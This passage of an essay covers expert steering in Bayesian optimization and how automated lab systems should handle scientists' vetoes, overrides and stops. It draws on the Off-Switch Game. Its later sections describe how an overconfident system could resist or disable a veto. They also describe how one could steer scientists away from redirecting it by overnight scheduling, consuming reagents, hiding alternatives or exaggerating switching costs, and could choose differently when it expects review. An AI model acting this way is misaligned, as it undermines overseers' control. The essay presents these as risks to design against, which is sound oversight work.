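Researchers have mostly tested expert steering in Bayesian optimization, where the aim is to find the best setting. In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024) let an expert choose each experiment from a short list. The list contained the program's top-scoring experiment and alternatives that scored well but differed clearly from one another.

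Their simulations varied how often an expert picked the best of four options. On functions with two variables and no measurement noise, the expert had to be right 75% of the time to beat the program working alone. When the noise was 5% of the function's range, choosing at random did as well as the program, and at 10% it did better. Some of the benefit therefore came from trying more varied settings, not from expertise. A simulated adversary who always picked the worst option slowed the search, and could do more harm when the list of options was longer.

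Six postgraduate chemical engineers then used the method on two simulated problems, designing a reactor and controlling a bioprocess. On average they did better than the program alone. Their lead on the reactor problem shrank over time, and much of their gain on the bioprocess came from the starting points they chose.

The participants also wanted a veto. One said, "I wish I could say that I don't like any of the solutions." Another chose a setting they expected to be poor to stop the program from proposing it again. Savage and del Rio Chanona had left out negative choices because these might bias the search and rule out the best setting. That risk is serious if the program learns from a veto that a whole region is bad. A veto that removed only the setting and its near neighbours would be much less risky, and would have saved the second participant a wasted run.

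### Advice that fades

CoExBO, a method that Adachi and colleagues published in 2024, asks an expert to compare pairs of settings and builds a model of the expert's preferences. It then averages that model's forecasts with those of a model fitted to the data. Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, adapted it for experiments that use lasers to compress fusion fuel. Both versions give the expert's preferences a weight of

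w = s² / (e² + γt²s² + s²)

where s is the uncertainty of the data model, e is the uncertainty of the preference model, t is the number of the current experiment, and γ sets how fast the advice fades. With γ at 0.1, as in the fusion study, and two equally uncertain models, the expert's weight is 48% at the first experiment, 22% at the fifth, 8% at the tenth and 2% at the twentieth.

What both papers call a no-harm guarantee rests on this fading. However bad the advice is, its weight approaches zero, so the program eventually behaves as if nobody had advised it. CoExBO's search is guaranteed to converge about as fast as it would without the expert, or faster. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues show only that the weight approaches zero in their own version, and they define "no-harm" as this long-run behaviour.

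The guarantee doesn't cover the early experiments, where the advice has the most influence. Fusion facilities typically fire 5 to 10 shots a day on a few days a year, so bad advice could waste most of a day before its influence faded. The guarantee also compares the program only with itself. If the data model is wrong, the laboratory is left relying on it as the expert's influence fades.

In the fusion test, two physicists compared 100 pairs of settings in about an hour. Experts then chose each shot from two proposals, one based on the data alone and one that also used those preferences. The method found the best setting in 4 simulated shots, while the other methods took 9. It had also learned from related simulations and used a new scoring rule, so the physicists' advice is only one possible reason for the improvement.

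Luna Gutierrez and colleagues also used simulated experts to test how the method handles poor advice. When the pairs came from the worst region of the search space, the method performed worse but still beat CoExBO, and on most tasks it matched a leading method that uses no expert. In another test, the expert's comparisons were right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and 75% was usually enough to help. An expert who is right half the time is only guessing, however, and neither test included one who was usually wrong, which is the case that matters most for a no-harm guarantee.

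### Paying for an opinion

An expert's time costs money, so a program can treat a question to the expert as another candidate experiment. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) treats each of the expert's comparisons as a noisy measurement. At every step, the program calculates how much a question and an experiment are each expected to improve its final choice, divides each expected improvement by the cost of that option, and picks the option with the higher result.

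In a simulated problem with six variables, the program never asked the expert for a comparison when one cost twice as much as an experiment. It spent 3% of its budget on comparisons when the two cost the same, 30% when an experiment cost five times as much as a comparison, and 41% when it cost twenty times as much. When an experiment cost five times as much, the program spent 95% of the first quarter of its budget on comparisons, but only 4% of the last quarter. The expert's influence declined without a preset schedule because further comparisons became less useful than measurements.

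The method beat CoExBO on all four test functions. However, the simulated expert's errors were random, so asking more questions averaged them out. A real expert who misunderstood the process would make the same error each time. Haltia and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats such errors as noise and leave a better treatment to future work.

The company could apply the same idea to a colleague's opinion. Suppose she can judge whether H is true with 65% accuracy, and an hour of her time costs $100. Her opinion has an EVSI of $2,500, or $25 per dollar spent, compared with $5 per dollar for the assay. But if the company can afford the knockout, it would run it and follow the result whatever she thought, so her opinion would add nothing to the launch decision. Her opinion is most useful when the budget is too small for the knockout.

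### Beliefs stated in words

Experts usually find it easier to describe what they know than to express it as a probability distribution. Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, use a language model to translate a description into a restricted formal language, once, before the search begins. A program with no randomness then converts it into a belief π(x) between 0 and 1 for each setting x, and a trust level α between 0.1 and 0.9. Every setting's usual score is multiplied by

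M(x) = (1 − α) + α × π(x)

In the earlier yield example, the expected improvement was 0.92 points at 32°C and 0.14 at 60°C. If an expert is convinced that the best yields are near 60°C, π is 1 there and 0 at 32°C. With α at 0.5, the score at 32°C falls to 0.46, which is still above the 0.14 at 60°C. With α at 0.9, it falls to 0.09, and the next run is at 60°C. The expert changes the choice only if α is above about 0.85.

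Because α can't exceed 0.9, the multiplier never falls below 0.1, and strong enough evidence can overcome any belief. Giroux and colleagues compare this with three other protections against bad advice:

- fading the advice on a fixed schedule, whatever the results show
- reducing its influence as results contradict it
- testing the belief and rejecting it if it fails.

HapBO can use an expert's advice without determining whether it is wrong, but its guarantee is loose. With exact measurements and a fixed statistical model, bad advice can make the theoretical limit on the shortfall from the best result up to ten times larger. Advice that is right about the best setting doesn't raise this limit, however wrong it is about other settings.

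On 40 tasks that involved tuning machine-learning models, HapBO took its prior beliefs from a language model. Its average shortfall was 0.0026, compared with 0.0092 for the same optimizer without a prior. The value of an expert's input is clearer in a test on choosing where to stimulate a rat's brain. There, the language model's own beliefs didn't help, but adding one informative sentence from an expert let HapBO match the ordinary optimizer's final result in less than half as many trials.

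When Giroux and colleagues deliberately described the worst setting as the best, HapBO performed worse at first, then recovered better than all but one of the rival methods given the same description. They warn that misleading advice can still make HapBO perform worse than ordinary optimization when there are few experiments. HapBO also fixes the scientist's belief before the search starts, so a scientist who learns something halfway through cannot update it.

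### A model of one researcher's judgement

A busy scientist can't answer every question, so in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built kkanbu, a program that answers on one researcher's behalf. It stores the researcher's values and ways of reasoning as a network of linked statements, and other agents consult it about what to read, test and analyse next. The team ran the same research loop with and without kkanbu on 11 lines of research into how a simulated four-legged robot avoids obstacles.

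The stand-in changed the direction of the research but didn't clearly improve the results. The best controller from training alone scored 91.0 without kkanbu and 88.5 with it, on a scale where 100 means the robot always reaches its goal. Only the loop with kkanbu adjusted controllers after training, and one adjustment raised a score from 87.5 to 92.4. The loop with kkanbu also carried lessons from one line of research to another. Without kkanbu, the system identified the same flaw in the training data separately in seven lines of research before acting on it in one of them.

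A different researcher ran each version, so some of these differences could be due to the operator. The instructions shared by both versions also already contained much of the researcher's taste, which may have hidden some of kkanbu's effect.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the stand-in sometimes relied on outdated memories, and that nothing checked its new answers against its earlier advice. In five of nine cases where the system flagged an answer as low-confidence, kkanbu gave it anyway, with a warning. A laboratory can reasonably use such a model to suggest directions, but it shouldn't let the model approve an experiment or lift a veto in the scientist's name.

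### Advice and authority

Giving an expert's advice less weight over time protects the search from bad advice, but it also weakens the scientist's control over the laboratory. CoExBO sets the weight by how many experiments have been run, regardless of when the advice was given. If a scientist discovers at the tenth experiment that a supplier has changed a reagent, and enters this as a preference, it gets the same 8% weight as a hunch entered before the first experiment.

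There is a good case for discounting experts' advice, because experts make mistakes and data should eventually outweigh a guess. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites a study of computer chip manufacturing by Kanarik and colleagues, in which experts sped up the early part of a search but the algorithm alone was more efficient later. Savage and del Rio Chanona discuss the same study and mention a possible reason, that experts tend to change only one or two variables at a time.

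The case for giving scientists lasting authority is that they often know things the model leaves out, such as whether a factory could make the product, whether a regulator would accept it, or whether a procedure is safe. More data on yield won't supply that knowledge. People also remain responsible for what the laboratory does. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) describes full autonomy as an unacceptable operational risk at national facilities shared by many research groups, because failures are expensive and the experiments vary so much.

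The same paper cites A-Lab, the automated materials laboratory at Berkeley, as an example of a scientific loop that runs without human supervision. But *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that people there still set the direction of research and decide what to test next. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labor in biomedicine, in which scientists choose the experiments and AI keeps the record linking each result to its hypothesis.

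A scientist's predictions about which setting will work should lose influence as data accumulate, but instructions about what to run, including vetoes, should keep their full force until the scientist withdraws them. The fusion method comes close to this, because the experts still choose between two proposals at every step after the influence of their earlier preferences has faded. It would come closer if they could also reject both proposals.

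If the scientist vetoes the knockout without a good reason, the company loses $5,500 in expected value by running the assay instead. That seems a reasonable price for letting her keep the veto when the model may be wrong. The system can calculate the loss each time, so she can decide whether her reason is worth that much.

### Why an uncertain system gains from correction

A system that calculates expected value might seem to have a reason to resist a veto, since the veto blocks the experiment it rates highest. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argue that the right kind of uncertainty gives it a reason to accept one. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. For a laboratory system, these correspond to running an experiment, dropping it, or proposing it to a scientist. The argument has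 four premises:

1. The system's aim is to do what is valuable to the scientist, not to maximize a fixed score.
2. It is unsure of that value, U, which could be positive or negative.
3. The scientist knows whether U is positive and approves the experiment only if it is.
4. Asking her costs nothing.

If the system proposes the experiment and waits, it gets U when U is positive and zero otherwise. On average that is at least as good as running the experiment or dropping it:

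E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the system estimates an 80% chance that the knockout is worth $9,500 to the company and a 20% chance that it would do $20,000 of harm, perhaps by using up cells that another project needs. Running it at once has an expected value of 0.8 × $9,500 − 0.2 × $20,000 = $3,600. Asking the scientist first has an expected value of 0.8 × $9,500 = $7,600, because she would stop the knockout if it would do harm. The system gains $4,000 by accepting her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same reasoning as in Good's theorem, with the scientist's decision as the free evidence.

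The main objection is that the system's incentive to ask disappears as it becomes sure of itself. If it put the chance of harm at 1%, asking would gain only $200, and at 0% it would gain nothing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states explicitly that the robot acts on its own subjective beliefs about U. An overconfident system would therefore expect little gain from asking even when the true risk was high, and the programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were very overconfident about their own work.

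Scientists also make mistakes. Suppose a scientist makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the experiment is good or bad. When the chance of harm is 20%, asking is better than acting as long as e is below about 34%. When the chance of harm is 1%, asking is better only if e is below about 2%. A system that is nearly certain an experiment is good will therefore rate acting above asking, even when the scientist is very reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, and give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't let a toddler switch it off.

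A system made as uncertain as possible would be too bad at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty lowers the value a system can produce, especially when it has more options. They also note that in their model the person is the only source of information about U. A system with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and decide for itself.

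The argument is a good reason to build systems that represent their uncertainty about what scientists want. But it doesn't justify leaving the veto to the system's calculation, since the incentive is weakest when the system is confidently wrong. The laboratory should enforce the veto separately. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a chemistry laboratory that does this. An agent chooses measurements within limits that a researcher has approved, but it can't change those limits or control the instrument directly. Software checks and logs every request, and nothing runs until a researcher has approved and enabled the campaign. Even with these restrictions, the agent correctly identified the best of the oxidants it was screening.

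### Disagreeing and complying

When a scientist overrides a recommendation, the system should state any disagreement once, with numbers, and then do as she asks. If she vetoes the knockout, it could reply:

> Running the assay instead of the knockout lowers the expected net value from $9,500 to $4,000. The assay would be better if the knockout's accuracy were below 84%. I have taken the knockout off the list and will run the assay next.

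The system should repeat its objection only if a new result changes its estimates, because repeating it otherwise would put pressure on the scientist without giving her new information. The system should not comply with a request for an experiment that the laboratory's safety limits bar, and no single scientist should be able to override those limits. The laboratory also needs to decide in advance whose instruction the system should follow if two scientists disagree.

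Stating the disagreement is worthwhile because scientists make slips too. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a team of AI agents that worked under one scientist at an X-ray facility for more than 50 hours. The scientist once gave a value that was wrong by a factor of ten, and the agents caught the error.

Over three sessions, the scientist asked for 23 changes to how the system chose its measurements, such as a new objective or search region. The first measurement under the new settings came a median of 22 minutes after the request. Similar changes had previously taken a few hours each, and complex ones could wait months for the next session. These results come from one scientist at one instrument, but they suggest that redirection can be fast enough to use during an experiment.

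The system should also check the next measurements, not just the settings file, to confirm that a redirection has taken effect. In one session, the scientist had set the smallest step between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart, and another agent corrected the code.

### Recording overrides

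For each override, the log should record who gave the instruction, when, what it covers, when it expires and any reason given. It should also record the system's forecasts for both the experiment it recommended and the one that replaced it. Luthra and colleagues kept complete transcripts, so they could trace who had proposed, approved and corrected each step. Between 44% and 52% of decisions drew on an idea or evidence from another participant, so a log that names only the person who gave the final instruction would often omit others who contributed.

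The laboratory can use the log to learn whether its scientists' overrides tend to help, but the comparison is incomplete because the rejected experiments have no results. Running a few of them later, with the scientist's agreement, would make the comparison fairer. The system shouldn't use the comparison to justify ignoring vetoes. If one scientist's overrides often turn out badly, her colleagues can discuss it with her.

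### Stopping in the middle of a run

Stopping a physical experiment safely may take several steps, because cutting the power alone could leave a reaction heating or a robot arm holding an open vial. The laboratory should define a safe stopping state for each procedure in advance. The stop control should work even if the agent has crashed. At the X-ray facility, the link between the agents and the instrument runs as a separate process that a person can stop at any time.

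A stopped system shouldn't resume its work just because its software has restarted. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), a paper on agents in automated laboratories, describes a controller that checks at start-up whether its last run was interrupted. If so, it puts the robot in an error state instead of resuming. A-Lab likewise halts and alerts a graduate student when a rack jams or a sample spills. An interrupted run should be recorded as incomplete, because recording it as a negative result would wrongly lower the probability of hypothesis H.

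Redirection mid-run also changes how the experiments compare, because money already spent no longer counts. Suppose the scientist mentions the masking gene after the company has spent $6,000 of the knockout's $8,000. Finishing the knockout would cost another $2,000 and be worth $7,500, so its net gain would be $5,500, compared with $4,000 for the assay. The system should tell her this, but stop the knockout if she still wants to.

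### Asking before irreversible steps

The system should ask before any irreversible step, such as using the last tissue sample. For other steps, it can use the off-switch calculation to decide whether a question is worth the interruption. If there is a 1% chance that the scientist would object, and a mistake would waste $500 of reagents, asking saves about $5 on average. If the mistake would do $20,000 of damage, asking saves about $200. A system that asked about everything would take up too much of the scientist's time, and she might start approving requests without reading them.

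If the scientist doesn't reply, the system should hold off on the irreversible step and continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It should ask early enough for her to answer before the sample spoils, since a question that arrives five minutes before the deadline leaves her little real choice.

### Leaving room for redirection

A system can follow every instruction and still make scientists less likely to redirect it. It could schedule a disputed experiment overnight, use up a reagent that the alternative needs, or start such a large batch that stopping would be expensive. It could also leave the second-best experiment out of its recommendation or exaggerate the cost of switching. The system could do all this without a deliberate plan. If developers reward it for finishing what it proposes, or count each override as a failure, training may favour any behaviour that reduces overrides.

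The system should leave the chance that a scientist will override it out of its score for an experiment. It can still account for delays and the value of keeping a sample for later, because these matter to the scientist too. Developers should reward accurate forecasts and useful results, not a low override rate.

A laboratory can test whether the system chooses differently when it expects review by giving fresh copies the same list of candidates, telling some that a scientist will review the choice and others that nobody will. The ranking and the stated costs should be the same, apart from variation between repeated runs. The laboratory can also check its logs for irreversible steps that cluster just before scheduled reviews or outside working hours.
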